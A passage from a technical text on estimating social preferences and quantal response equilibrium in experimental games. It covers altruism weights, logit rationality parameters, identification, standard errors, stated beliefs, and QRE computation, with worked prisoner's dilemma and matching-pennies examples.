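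The students also gave more when one person received all the benefit than when three people shared the same total. Linear altruism can't explain this, because it depends only on the total. A curved utility function, in which the value of another cent depends on how much people already have, predicted the averages somewhat better. It also predicted the choices of 12 new students, including some choices in games with groups of 12.

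Goeree and colleagues' estimates gave little support to inequity aversion. Envy was −0.22 (standard error 0.03), which means that players liked others to earn more than they did, and guilt was 0.05 (standard error 0.03). However, *Motives for Giving*, by Ashley, Ball and Eckel, reanalyzed two well-known public goods experiments and found support for inequality aversion but little for altruism, warm glow or reciprocity. It examined how people responded to what others had done, which the ten-game design rules out. People may dislike earning less than someone who has just contributed less than they did, and still not mind if a stranger earns more.

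### Doubts about other people's altruism

If people differ in altruism, each player has to guess how altruistic the other is. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) studies players who know their own altruism weight but not the other's, and who may disagree about how altruistic people generally are. The paper contains theorems and numerical examples but no new data.

A player who makes no errors cooperates if their altruism weight is above the value at which ΔU is zero. In the example game this cut-off is (1 + p)/(4 − p), which rises from 1/4 to 2/3 as p goes from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, p must equal the share of players whose weight is above the cut-off. If weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3, and everyone knows this, the equilibrium cooperation rate is 54%.

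Hashidate proves that such a game has only one symmetric equilibrium when T − R is at least as large as P − S, as it is here. When T − R is smaller, a player who expects more cooperation needs less altruism to cooperate, and there can be several equilibria. For example, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −2 and altruism weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria, because players do what they expect everyone else to do.

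The model can also let players distrust their own beliefs. A player starts with a best guess about how altruism is distributed, then shifts it towards less altruistic types. The parameter θ measures the player's confidence in the guess. In the example game, the player multiplies the probability of each weight a by exp(−(7a − 3)/θ) and rescales the results to add up to one. A very confident player hardly changes the guess, while one with θ close to zero expects to meet the least altruistic type.

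Hashidate's condition for cooperation to survive is that the shifted belief still gives weights above 3/7 a probability of at least one half. The best guess must also meet this condition before the shift, and θ must be above a threshold. The theorem requires only that the best guess give these weights some positive probability, but the proof needs one half. If the best guess is uniform between 1/4 and 2/3, the probability is 57% before the shift, and the threshold for θ is about 5 points.

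This result is less convincing than the cut-off rule, and the two conflict in the example game. Pessimism makes an altruist more willing to cooperate there, because a defector gains more from the altruist's cooperation than a cooperator would, and the altruist gives up less. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the cut-off falls from 0.47 to 0.35. The survival condition implies the opposite because it leaves out the player's own altruism, using a shortcut from the case where everyone's altruism is public knowledge. Hashidate acknowledges that the shortcut is an approximation, exact only at p = 0.5. A proposition about the public-knowledge case also can't be right as stated. It implies that when T − R is smaller than P − S, two completely selfish players always cooperate, although each would earn more by defecting.

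Hashidate also adds logit errors to the players' choices. If players fully trust their beliefs, the model reduces to ordinary QRE with altruism, and if λ also goes to infinity, it reduces to the equilibrium without errors. Hashidate describes this as a formal connection between models, and the conclusions about cooperation don't depend on it.

The prediction about confidence could be tested by comparing people who are equally altruistic and state the same belief about their partner, but differ in how sure they are of it. Hashidate predicts that the surer people will cooperate more. By the cut-off rule, this should happen only in games where T − R is smaller than P − S. In the example game, the surer people should cooperate less, so a good test would include both kinds of game.

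## Estimating the rationality parameter and utility coefficients together

A researcher who leaves altruism out of the utility function gets a lower λ from generous choices. One who includes it has to estimate λ and the altruism weight a from the same choices, and some data can't separate them. Suppose for now that the researcher knows each player's belief p, because the experimenter either told the players how often others cooperate or asked them to guess. (Beliefs computed from an equilibrium complicate matters, because they change whenever λ does.)

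### The joint likelihood

Number the decisions from 1 to N. Let yₜ be 1 if the player cooperates in decision t and 0 otherwise, and let Pₜ be the logit probability of cooperating. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(λ, a) = Σ [yₜ log Pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − Pₜ)]

It depends on a because ΔU now has two parts. One is the change in the player's own expected payoff from cooperating, x, and the other is the change in the other player's, z:

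x = p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P)

z = p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P)

ΔU = x + az

In the example game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), x is −(1 + p) and z is 4 − p. Inserting the logit rule turns the log-likelihood into

ℓ(λ, a) = Σ [yₜλΔUₜ − log(1 + exp(λΔUₜ))]

Its slope is Σ(yₜ − Pₜ)ΔUₜ with respect to λ, and λΣ(yₜ − Pₜ)zₜ with respect to a. If λ is positive, both slopes are zero when

Σ(yₜ − Pₜ)xₜ = 0 and Σ(yₜ − Pₜ)zₜ = 0

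At the best fit, the predicted total payoff that players give up by cooperating therefore equals the total they actually gave up, given their beliefs. The predicted and actual totals passed on to others are also equal. The selfish model has to match only the total given up.

### A regression on two payoff differences

Multiplying out λΔU gives

log-odds = λx + λaz = b₁x + b₂z

This is a logistic regression of the choice on the two payoff differences, with no constant, and any statistics package can run it. The first coefficient, b₁, estimates λ, and the ratio b₂/b₁ estimates a. The log-likelihood is concave in b₁ and b₂, so any local maximum the software finds is also the global maximum.

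The regression has no constant because the model predicts 50% cooperation when neither player's payoff depends on the choice. A constant would represent either a warm glow from cooperating or the habits that Matějka and McKay's model of inattention allows for.

Economists who study consumer choice use the same ratio. In *Discrete Choice Modeling* (2014), willingness to pay for a feature is the feature's coefficient divided by the income coefficient. Here, *a* is the number of points a player would give up for the other player to get one more.

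We can't also estimate a free weight on the player's own payoff. If that weight is w and the weight on the other's payoff is v, the regression recovers only the products λw and λv. Doubling both weights and halving λ changes none of the predictions. Bierlaire notes that researchers commonly set λ to 1 and estimate the weights. Setting w to 1 instead fits equally well, and λ then measures how closely choices follow payoffs.

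Estimates from different papers may need converting before they can be compared. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) give an altruist weight β on the other's payoff and 1 − β on their own. Their β = 0.2 with λ = 1 describes the same behavior as a = 0.25 with λ = 0.8 in the form that puts weight a on the other's payoff and 1 on one's own.

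The ratio a is often more stable than λ. Hess and Train (2017) point out that people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model have smaller coefficients on every variable in it. If both coefficients shrink by the same proportion, λ falls and a stays the same.

Van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment gives some evidence of this. Their 136 participants in Tilburg each made decisions in 18 games of three kinds. The main model has utility coefficients for envy, guilt and Kantian concern. Its noise parameter divides utility, so λ is the inverse of that parameter. When they let λ differ between the three kinds of game, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 per point, but none of the three utility coefficients changed by more than 0.02.

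### Why one game is not enough

Suppose 40% of players cooperate in the example game, and all of them have p = 0.5. Then x is −1.5, z is 3.5 and the log-odds of cooperating are −0.405, so

λ(−1.5 + 3.5a) = −0.405

This is one equation with two unknowns. Selfish players with λ = 0.27 satisfy it, and so do altruists with a = 0.31 and λ = 1. It has infinitely many other solutions, and all of them give the data the same likelihood, so adding more players would not help distinguish them.

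A second game with R = 4 would. Cooperating now loses the player only 1 point and gains the other 4, whatever the other does, so beliefs don't matter in this game. The selfish players should cooperate 43% of the time and the altruists 56%. Each possible result in the second game leads to its own pair of estimates:

| Cooperation when R = 4 | λ | a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.08 | −1.00 |
| 43% | 0.27 | 0 |
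| 50% | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 56% | 1.00 | 0.31 |

If the higher reward had no effect, the model could fit that result only if players were spiteful and chose almost at random. If cooperation fell below about 39%, λ would have to be negative. Otherwise two parameters can fit two cooperation rates perfectly, so we need a third game to test the model.

The second game helps because it changes the ratio of the player's loss to the other's gain, −x/z, from 0.43 to 0.25. This ratio is the altruism weight at which a player would be indifferent. To identify λ and a, the data must include at least two decisions with different ratios (and λ must not be zero). Doubling every payoff in the example game makes x = −3 and z = 7, but the ratio stays at 0.43, so λ and a still can't be estimated separately. Palfrey and Prisbrey varied the ratio in their public goods experiments by using random token values, which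 changed the contributor's loss but not the benefit to others.

In general, the data identify all the coefficients only if they meet a rank condition. In a table with one row for each decision, one column for the own-payoff difference and one for each additional motive, no column can be a weighted sum of the others. Altruism and Kantian concern fail this condition when every player has p = 0.5, because their columns are then identical, as the previous section showed.

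Differences in beliefs can also provide the variation. In the example game, the ratio is 1/4 for a player who is sure the other will defect and 2/3 for one who is sure the other will cooperate. One game is then enough in principle, provided that the recorded beliefs match what players actually thought. In a game where R + P = T + S, neither x nor z depends on p, so differences in beliefs provide no variation.

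Some decisions carry no information about λ. Bland's textbook chapter *Application: Some more extensions to the logit quantal response equilibrium model* uses an experiment in which one player decides whether to attack and the other decides whether to be on alert. In one of its three treatments, the model predicts that risk-neutral players will choose each action half the time at every λ. Those choices help estimate the model only when Bland adds risk aversion.

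In the logit model, if a is already known, a decision's information about λ is P(1 − P)ΔU². This is zero when the player is indifferent and close to zero when one action is so much better that everyone takes it. It is highest when people take the better action about 92% of the time. If λ is known instead, the information about a is λ²P(1 − P)z², which for a given z is highest when the player is indifferent. A good experiment therefore includes some close decisions and some fairly easy ones.

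### When the model leaves out a motive

An altruist with a = 0.6 and λ = 2 has ΔU = −1.5 + 2.1 = 0.6 in the example game at p = 0.5, so they cooperate 77% of the time. The selfish logit model can't predict a cooperation rate above 50%, so its best estimate of λ is zero, the same as for someone tossing a coin.

Weaker altruism causes a less obvious error. The table shows the selfish estimate for players who all have λ = 2.

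| True altruism weight a | Cooperation | λ in the selfish model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 1.07 |
| 0.4 | 45% | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 77% | 0 |

The selfish model can also overestimate λ, which makes a player look more rational than they are. An envious player who loses 0.4 for every point by which the other is ahead has ΔU = −2.5 instead of −1.5, so the selfish model overestimates their λ by two thirds.

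With several games, a motive missing from the model leaves a pattern in its prediction errors. Suppose the players have a = 0.31 and λ = 1, so that 40% cooperate when R = 3 and 56% when R = 4. The selfish model fits best at λ = 0.11, which predicts 46% and 47%, too high in the first game and too low in the second. Detecting this requires comparing predicted and actual rates game by game, because the model gets the overall cooperation rate nearly right.

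Assumptions about risk and beliefs affect the estimates too. The table shows Van Leeuwen and Alger's results when they fit one set of coefficients to the 112 people in their main sample.

| Assumptions | Envy | Guilt | Kantian concern | Log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated beliefs, no risk aversion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | −2,441 |
| Stated beliefs, logarithmic utility of money | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 | −2,357 |
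| Actual frequencies as beliefs, no risk aversion | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.27 | −2,690 |

Estimated guilt disappears when the model allows for risk aversion. Some of the games were ultimatum games, in which one player can propose an equal split or keep more and risk a rejection that leaves both with little. People may propose the equal split because they dislike being ahead (guilt) or because they want to avoid the risk. If the model leaves out risk aversion, the estimate of guilt includes this caution. Van Leeuwen and Alger fixed the shape of the utility curve in advance, so allowing for risk aversion adds no parameters, and it raises the log-likelihood by 84.

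The estimates show some Kantian concern in all three versions, but its size varies almost threefold. The standard error of 0.01 in the first row measures only sampling error, not uncertainty about which version to use.

### Standard errors

The package that runs the regression reports standard errors for b₁ and b₂. The first is the standard error of λ. For a, which is a ratio, researchers usually use the delta method, which approximates the ratio by a straight line near the estimates:

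Var(a) ≈ [Var(b₂) − 2a Cov(b₁, b₂) + a² Var(b₁)] / b₁²

Suppose 100 people play the game with R = 3 and 40 of them cooperate, while another 100 play it with R = 4 and 50 cooperate. The estimates are λ = 0.65, with a standard error of 0.43, and a = 0.25, with a standard error of 0.08. The altruism coefficient a appears to be more precisely estimated than λ, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40.

This interval is far too narrow because the delta method's straight-line approximation fails when b₁ could be close to zero, and here b₁ is only one and a half standard errors above zero. It is safer to try each value of the altruism weight a, find the best λ for it, and keep every a whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Here, that keeps every a below about 0.39, including zero and all negative values, which represent spite. With 1,000 players in each game and the same cooperation rates,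 the safer method gives an interval from 0.18 to 0.29, close to the delta method's 0.20 to 0.30.

Both methods assume the decisions are independent. But someone who is unusually generous in one game will probably be generous in the next, so we learn less about the population from ten decisions by one person than from one decision by each of ten people. If each person makes ten decisions and the correlation between them is 0.3, the standard error of the overall cooperation rate should be 1.9 times as large as the usual formula gives. Comparisons between games can instead become more precise, because each person's general level of generosity cancels out.

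Clustered standard errors handle both cases. The researcher adds up the terms (yₜ − Pₜ)xₜ and (yₜ − Pₜ)zₜ for each person and calculates the standard errors from how much these totals vary between people. Alternatively, the researcher can repeatedly draw people at random with replacement, keeping all of each person's observations together, and re-estimate the model each time.

### Estimates at zero and infinity

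When λ is zero, a has no effect on the predicted choices, so every value of a fits equally well. When the estimate of λ is near zero, the estimate of a is the ratio of two small, uncertain numbers and can take almost any value.

When some altruism weight a explains every choice without error, λ has no finite estimate. Suppose someone defects when R = 3 and cooperates when R = 4. Any a between 0.25 and 0.43 explains both choices, so the likelihood keeps rising as λ increases. The software may stop with a warning or report an enormous λ with an even larger standard error. The researcher can still report the range for a.

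Three of the 32 students in the public goods experiment by Goeree and colleagues never contributed anything. Any sufficiently low altruism weight explains this, and the likelihood is highest as the weight approaches minus infinity. Goeree and colleagues left these three out when they estimated a separate weight for each student, and noted that counting them as zeros would lower the average from 0.12 to 0.11. But the data don't favor zero over −1 or −10, so the average could be anything below 0.11. The median is a better summary because it is 0.14 for all 32 students as long as the three weights are below that value.

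Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated separate coefficients for each of 136 people from their choices in 18 games. They left 24 people out of the main analysis because each had at least one coefficient above 2 in absolute value. They suggest that these people followed some other rule or chose too erratically for any utility function to explain. They report that including everyone gives noisier but similar results. Still, excluding people based on their estimates could make the remaining group look more consistent than people in general.

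A researcher can keep such people in the data by adding information from outside their own choices. Bland does this with prior distributions, which make extreme values less plausible. Bland's richest model also assumes that each person's λ and risk aversion come from a common distribution, so someone whose choices provide little information gets an estimate close to the average.

### Testing whether a motive belongs in the model

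A likelihood-ratio test compares a model with a restricted version of itself. The statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. If the restriction removes one parameter and is correct, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples of independent decisions.

Goeree and colleagues report a log-likelihood of −1,010.4 for a model with both altruism and warm glow. Removing warm glow lowers it to −1,011.3, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1.8, so the model doesn't need warm glow to fit the data. Removing altruism instead lowers it to −1,020.2, which gives a statistic of 19.6, so altruism should stay. The likelihood-ratio test can't compare a model with only altruism to one with only warm glow, because neither is a restricted version of the other.

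The threshold for a likelihood-ratio test is lower when the restriction puts a parameter at the edge of its range. Goeree and colleagues also let the altruism weight vary randomly, which raised the log-likelihood from −1,011.3 to −1,006.9. The restricted model sets the weight's standard deviation to zero, the lowest value it can take. Random error can push the estimate away from zero in only one direction, so the 5% threshold is 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. The test statistic is 8.8, well above both.

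Giving each student a separate weight raised the log-likelihood much further, to −847.1. That figure leaves out the three students who never contributed, but the comparison is still valid because they would add zero to the log-likelihood. As each one's weight goes to minus infinity, the probability of all their choices goes to one. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 328 for 31 extra parameters. With only ten decisions per student, the usual thresholds are unreliable, but we would expect a value of around 31 if the students were equally altruistic. The random-weight model probably gained so little because it drew a new weight for each decision and so couldn't represent people who are consistently generous or selfish.

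To test whether people choose at random, it is better to check whether b₁ and b₂ are both zero than whether λ is zero, because a has no effect on the choice probabilities when λ = 0. The 5% critical value for two restrictions is 5.99. In the two-game example with 100 players in each game, the test statistic is 4.0, so we can't rule out that everyone chose at random.

### Checking the method on simulated players

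Before running an experiment, a researcher can check whether the planned games are informative enough. The researcher simulates the choices of players with known coefficients, estimates the coefficients from those choices, and compares the estimates with the true values.

Suppose the players in the two-game design have λ = 1 and a = 0.31. With 25 players in each game, about one simulated experiment in eight would produce a negative estimate of λ. With 100 in each game, about 1% would.

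Van Leeuwen and Alger simulated 500 people playing their 18 games at three levels of noise. When λ was 2 per point, they recovered nearly every person's coefficients accurately. At 0.2, most of the estimates were still close to the true values. At 0.05, many were far off, though the estimates still correlated strongly with the true values. The median person in their main sample had a λ of about 0.22, close to the middle case.

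The real data were probably less informative than the simulated data, because the real participants' beliefs were highly correlated with their actions. The simulated players' beliefs were random numbers between 0 and 1, unrelated to their preferences. A recovery simulation also can't reveal a missing motive, because the simulated players have only the motives the researcher gave them.

### Errors in stated beliefs

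Stated beliefs can be wrong in two ways, and these have different effects on the estimates.

People may report carelessly. Suppose a researcher has only the example game and relies on differences in beliefs to separate λ from a. The model then says that

log-odds = λ(4a − 1) − λ(1 + a)p

Random errors in p make choices look less responsive to beliefs than they are, so the estimate of λ(1 + a) moves towards zero. If the stated beliefs are pure noise and 40% of players cooperate, the best fit is a = −1 and λ = 0.08, so careless answers can make altruists look spiteful. The same happens in any symmetric prisoner's dilemma whose ΔU depends on beliefs. Players with a = −1 care only about the difference between their own payoff and the other player's, and cooperating lowers this difference by T − S whatever the other player does.

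People may also report beliefs that match their own choices. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, cooperators expected much more cooperation than defectors did. Suppose that in the example game, players who state a belief of 25% cooperate 30% of the time, and those who state 75% cooperate 60% of the time. The regression gives a = 0.47 and λ = −1.7. The value of a looks reasonable, but the negative λ means that players tend to choose the action they like less, so a researcher who reported only a would miss the problem. Altruists who expect others to be like themselves could produce this pattern of beliefs and choices without any unusual preferences.

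Van Leeuwen and Alger asked participants for their choices in each game and then for their beliefs, and paid them for accurate beliefs. They also re-estimated the model assuming that everyone knew the actual frequencies. As the table above shows, the coefficients on envy and Kantian concern more than doubled, and the coefficient on guilt fell to zero. λ fell from 0.14 to 0.09 per point.

The stated beliefs fit much better, by 249 points of log-likelihood. This could mean that people act on their own beliefs, which differ from the true frequencies. But the fit would also be better if people chose first and then stated beliefs that justified their choices. Asking for beliefs may also change behavior. Van Leeuwen and Alger cite three public goods experiments, in which asking for beliefs lowered contributions in one, raised them in another and had no effect in the third.

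The safest way to avoid these problems is to use several games with R + P = T + S but different ratios of the player's loss to the other's gain. For altruists with logit errors, beliefs then have no effect on ΔU, so all the variation in ΔU comes from the payoffs the experimenter chose. The public goods games of Goeree and colleagues have this property. If players were also motivated by reciprocity or guilt, their beliefs would affect ΔU even in these games.

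### Other places to put the noise

Logit is a random utility model, which adds a random error to the value of each action. *The Econometric Modelling of Social Preferences* (Conte and Moffatt, 2010) contrasts this with random behavior models, in which people work out their best action and then depart from it. *Structural modeling of altruistic giving* (Breitmoser, 2010) adds random taste models, in which the altruism weight changes from one decision to the next.

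These models can fit the same data with different estimates. In the two-game example, 40% of players cooperate when R = 3 and 50% when R = 4. The logit model fits these rates with a = 0.25 and λ = 0.65. The random taste model fits them equally well with no errors and altruism weights normally distributed with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.70. Doubling every payoff would distinguish the models, because only the logit prediction would change.

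In the later comparison, Breitmoser tested how well each model predicts choices in games that weren't used to estimate it. The data were eight dictator-game decisions by each of 176 people and the ten public goods decisions by each of Goeree and colleagues' 32 students. Breitmoser divided the games into four groups and predicted the choices in each group using models estimated on the other three. All the models allowed for several types of people, and Breitmoser estimated all the parameters jointly because estimating some first and then treating them as known can give inconsistent results.

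| Model | Dictator games | Public goods games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly random choice | −5,814 | −1,043 |
| Linear regression on the payoffs | −3,977 | −950 |
| Random behavior | −2,917 | −949 |
| Random taste | −2,907 | −1,184 |
| Logit | −3,113 | −983 |
| Logit with correlated errors | −2,820 | −945 |

The numbers are log-likelihoods for the predicted games, so higher is better. In the public goods games, the random taste model predicted choices less well than uniformly random choice did. In the earlier paper, Breitmoser had calculated how much weight a person would have to put on others, relative to themselves, to give the average amount in each game. The largest relative weight was 3 times the smallest in the dictator games and 9 times in the public goods games. Giving was also more efficient in the public goods games, where a dollar given up could produce as much as 18 dollars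 for others, so a small change in altruism could greatly change the best gift.

Fitting the random behavior model to the full dictator data produced six types of people, but only four remained distinct when the model was used to predict new games. Breitmoser attributes this to the model's assumption that errors are equally large regardless of the cost of giving. In the data, gifts varied more when giving was cheap, as random utility models predict. Ordinary logit produced seven types, and all seven remained distinct, even though its predictions were less accurate.

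In the public goods games, logit with correlated errors did better than random behavior and simple regression, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model improves on ordinary logit by letting the distribution of gifts have a sharper or flatter peak around the best amount. A prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, so there is no such peak to fit.

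## Estimation when beliefs come from equilibrium

Most experiments record what people chose but not what they expected others to do. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) supplies the missing beliefs by assuming that they are correct. This makes λ harder to estimate, because beliefs then change with λ, and the expected payoff differences can change with them. The previous section's logistic regression requires those differences to stay fixed.

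In their 2016 book on QRE, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey describe two ways to deal with this. The equilibrium correspondence approach searches among the equilibria themselves:

1. Start at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random.
2. Raise λ in small steps and solve for the QRE at each step.
3. Calculate the log-likelihood of the observed choices at each QRE.
4. Report the QRE with the highest log-likelihood, and its λ.

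The empirical payoff approach never solves for an equilibrium:

1. Count how often players in each role chose each action.
2. Calculate the expected payoff of each action against those frequencies.
3. Hold these payoffs fixed and find the λ at which ordinary logit responses fit the choices best.

The second approach comes from *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortacsu, 2003), which studies auctions with many possible bids. Players in a QRE have correct beliefs, so in a large sample the observed frequencies are close to what players believed, and a researcher can use those frequencies in place of beliefs.

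### Two estimates from the same choices

Suppose an experimenter assigns equal numbers of people to be row and column players in the example game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). Row players cooperate 40% of the time and column players 20%.

Every QRE of this game is symmetric, so the equilibrium correspondence approach has to predict the same cooperation rate π for both roles. The log-likelihood per pair of players is

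0.6 log π + 1.4 log(1 − π)

which peaks at π = 0.3, the average of the two rates. The equilibrium condition then gives λ:

log(0.3/0.7) = −λ(1 + 0.3), so λ = 0.847/1.3 = 0.65

In the empirical payoff approach, row players face opponents who cooperate 20% of the time, so cooperating loses them 1.2 points. Column players face opponents who cooperate 40% of the time and lose 1.4 points. The predicted cooperation rates are

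P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2λ)) and P₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(1.4λ))

and the log-likelihood is highest when

1.2P₁ + 1.4P₂ = 1.2 × 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.76

The solution is λ = 0.68, with predicted rates of 30.7% for row players and 27.9% for column players. Because these rates differ, they are not a QRE of the game at any λ.

The empirical payoff estimate is higher here because the column players, who lose more by cooperating, also cooperate less, as the logit rule predicts. In the laboratory game with T = 10, R = 8, P = 3.5 and S = 0, a player loses less by cooperating when the other player is more likely to cooperate. With the same cooperation rates as here, the column players would cooperate less even though they would lose less by cooperating, so the empirical payoff estimate would be lower, at 0.270, than the 0.278 from the equilibrium correspondence. Bland and Turocy prove the general rule for a family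 of games that includes the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. If both roles mostly defect but at different rates, the empirical payoff approach gives a higher λ than the equilibrium correspondence when R + P is less than T + S, a lower λ when R + P is greater, and the same λ when the two sums are equal.

They also prove that the two approaches agree exactly whenever the observed frequencies are themselves a QRE. This is always true of pooled data from one symmetric prisoner's dilemma if the cooperation rate is below 50%, because any such rate is a QRE for some λ. When one λ is fitted to several games, the estimates can differ, though not necessarily by much. For the four games of Charness and colleagues, the equilibrium correspondence gives a λ of 0.27 per dollar and the empirical payoff approach gives 0.28.

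If players are in a QRE with a common λ, both estimates approach the true value as the sample grows, so a large gap between them in a large sample is evidence against the model. In the 40% and 20% example, the difference in behavior between the two roles is more direct evidence. With 100 players in each role, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 experiments.

### Ochs's matching pennies

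The estimates can differ far more in games where the Nash equilibrium requires players to randomise. Jack Ochs published an experiment on one such game in 1995, and McKelvey and Palfrey used the data when they introduced QRE. The row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player gets 4 if the choices are Up and Left and 1 if they are Down and Right, and the column player gets nothing in either case. For the other two combinations, the column player gets 1 and the row player gets nothing.

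In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time, which makes the column player indifferent between Left and Right. The column player chooses Left 20% of the time, which makes the row player indifferent between Up and Down (4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8). In a QRE, the row player chooses Up more than half the time because of the payoff of 4. As λ increases from zero, the probability of Up rises from 50% to about 62% and then falls back towards 50%, while the probability of Left falls from 50% towards 20%.

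Bland and Turocy (*Games and Economic Behavior*, March 2026) fitted each block of periods both ways. Each cell shows the probabilities of Up and Left as percentages, and λ is measured per US cent at 1982 prices.

| Periods | Observed | Equilibrium correspondence | Empirical payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 53%, 37% | 62%, 38% (λ = 1.86) | 56%, 49% (λ = 1.01) |
| 17–32 | 57%, 39% | 61%, 41% (λ = 1.57) | 60%, 44% (λ = 1.52) |
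| 33–48 | 61%, 30% | 61%, 30% (λ = 3.31) | 62%, 38% (λ = 3.34) |
| 49–52 | 46%, 29% | 50%, 20% (λ = ∞) | 50%, 50% (λ = 0) |

In the last block, one approach yields an estimate of Nash equilibrium play, while the other, which treats the observed average payoffs as fixed, yields random choice. The column players chose Left 28.5% of the time, so the row players earned an average of 4 × 0.285 = 1.14 from Up and 0.715 from Down. They chose Up only 45.5% of the time, even though it paid more. As a result, the column players earned an average of 0.545 from Left and 0.455 from Right, so they too chose the better action less than half the time. With these payoffs fixed, any positive λ predicts that both roles choose the better action more than half the time, so the best estimate of λ is zero.

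The equilibrium correspondence approach instead selects the QRE that makes the observed frequencies most probable. In no QRE is the probability of Up below 50%. Of the available points, the Nash equilibrium fits best, with an average log-likelihood of −1.31 per pair of choices, compared with −1.39 for random play.

The second estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the row players had chosen Up 51% of the time, Right would have become the column players' better action, and the empirical payoff estimate would have jumped from 0 to about 1.65. This sensitivity is unavoidable near an equilibrium in which players randomise, because they are almost indifferent there and a few choices can decide which action looks better. The last block also covers only four periods, so chance could explain some of the shortfall in Up.

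The estimates of λ in periods 33 to 48 are almost identical, but the predictions for Left are 8 percentage points apart. Similar estimates of λ can produce different predictions because the two approaches calculate payoffs against different opponents.

### How large the bias is

Simulating players with a known λ makes it possible to check which estimate is closer to the true value. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, simulated 100 experiments on Ochs's game, each with 50 plays and λ = 1.5. The equilibrium correspondence estimates averaged 1.50 and the empirical payoff estimates averaged 1.35. The empirical payoff estimate was lower in 86 of the 100 experiments. With only 50 plays, however, either estimate could be far off in a single experiment. The equilibrium correspondence estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2.

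Bland and Turocy ran a similar test with a two-bidder auction in which each bidder knows only their own value for the object. They compared a version with higher possible values to one with lower possible values. The true λ was 16, and the median equilibrium correspondence estimate was about 16 in both versions. The median empirical payoff estimate was 15.0 with higher values but 12.9 with lower values, so a researcher using the second method might wrongly conclude that people bid less precisely when values are low.

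The empirical payoff approach seems to distort utility coefficients less. When Bland and Turocy gave the simulated bidders a "joy of winning" worth 1, the approach's worst median estimate was 0.96. Turocy estimated risk aversion from 30 simulated experiments on another matching pennies game, where the true coefficient was 0.44. Both approaches overestimated it by the same amount, averaging 0.55. These results cover only two kinds of game, and it is hard to know whether the shortcut is harmless in a given experiment without solving for the equilibrium anyway.

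### Following the curve

Solving for QRE at many values of λ is quicker if each solution helps to find the next. Path-following methods do this in two alternating steps, a prediction and a correction. We can carry them out by hand for the example game. Let ℓ be the log-odds of cooperating, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)). The QRE condition is

ℓ + λ(1 + p) = 0

and differentiating it gives the slope of the curve of equilibria:

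dℓ/dλ = −(1 + p) / (1 + λp(1 − p))

1. At λ = 0, p is 50% and the slope is −1.5. Following a straight line to λ = 0.5 predicts ℓ = −0.75, or 32.1% cooperation.
2. At that point the left side of the QRE condition is −0.09 instead of zero. Newton's method divides this error by the rate at which it changes with ℓ, which is 1.11, and subtracts the result from ℓ. The corrected value is ℓ = −0.67, or 33.9% cooperation, which is the QRE to three digits.
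3. The slope there is −1.20. Another prediction and correction lead to 22.7% cooperation at λ = 1.

In the 40% and 20% example, the likelihood peaks where predicted cooperation is 30%. The best λ therefore lies between 0.5 and 1, and shorter steps would find 0.65. Searching for the peak adds almost no computing time, because the software already has the slopes used in the search.

Practical implementations adjust the length of each step. According to *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, if a prediction needs many corrections, the step was too long and the next one should be shorter. If it needs few, the next step can be longer. Implementations also work with the logarithms of the probabilities, because predictions of the probabilities themselves can fall below zero or above one.

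Repeated substitution, in which each logit response becomes the next guess, is simpler and works at every λ in the example game. In Ochs's game it fails once λ exceeds about 2.5. If the row player's guessed probability of Up is slightly too high, the column player's response is too low, which makes the row player's next response too low, and the errors grow with each substitution. The estimate of λ for periods 33 to 48 is 3.31, so this method could not have found it. Turocy writes in his notebook about people who use such methods at various values of λ: "These are wrong; do not listen to them!" That warning is too strong for a prisoner's dilemma with selfish players, but it is good advice for software that has to handle any game.

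McKelvey and Palfrey used a grid search, which evaluates the likelihood at a list of values of λ. The search can miss a peak that lies between two of these values. Bland and Turocy report numerical problems when λ is large. If a game has several QREs at the same λ, the solver may jump from one to another between grid points, which makes the likelihood jump too.

The amount of computation in the equilibrium correspondence approach depends mainly on the number of possible outcomes. Every action has positive probability in a QRE, so calculating expected payoffs means going through every combination of actions. A prisoner's dilemma has four combinations, while a game in which four people each choose one of 26 contributions has 456,976. The empirical payoff approach requires going through them only once. Neither approach requires this in linear public goods games, because what other people contribute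 doesn't affect the cost of contributing.

In 2016, Turocy put the practical limit for path-following at around 100 strategies in total. Bland and Turocy later traced the equilibria of a two-bidder auction with 50 types of bidder and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. They conclude that computing time is rarely a good reason to use the empirical payoff approach in two-player games. Computation can still be slow for games with many players, and no known method has a worst-case running time that stays manageable as games grow.

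### When the curve has more than one branch

The principal branch, which starts at random choice, may not contain the best-fitting QRE. In the stag hunt from an earlier section (T = 2.5), ΔU is 1.5p − 1 and cooperation never exceeds 50% on the principal branch. A second branch exists only for λ above about 6.2. It starts at the equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, and λ falls along it until a turning point at about 88% cooperation. λ then rises again as the branch approaches the equilibrium in which players cooperate two thirds of the time. A method that increases λ at every step can't follow the branch past the turning point, so path-following software steps by distance along the curve instead.

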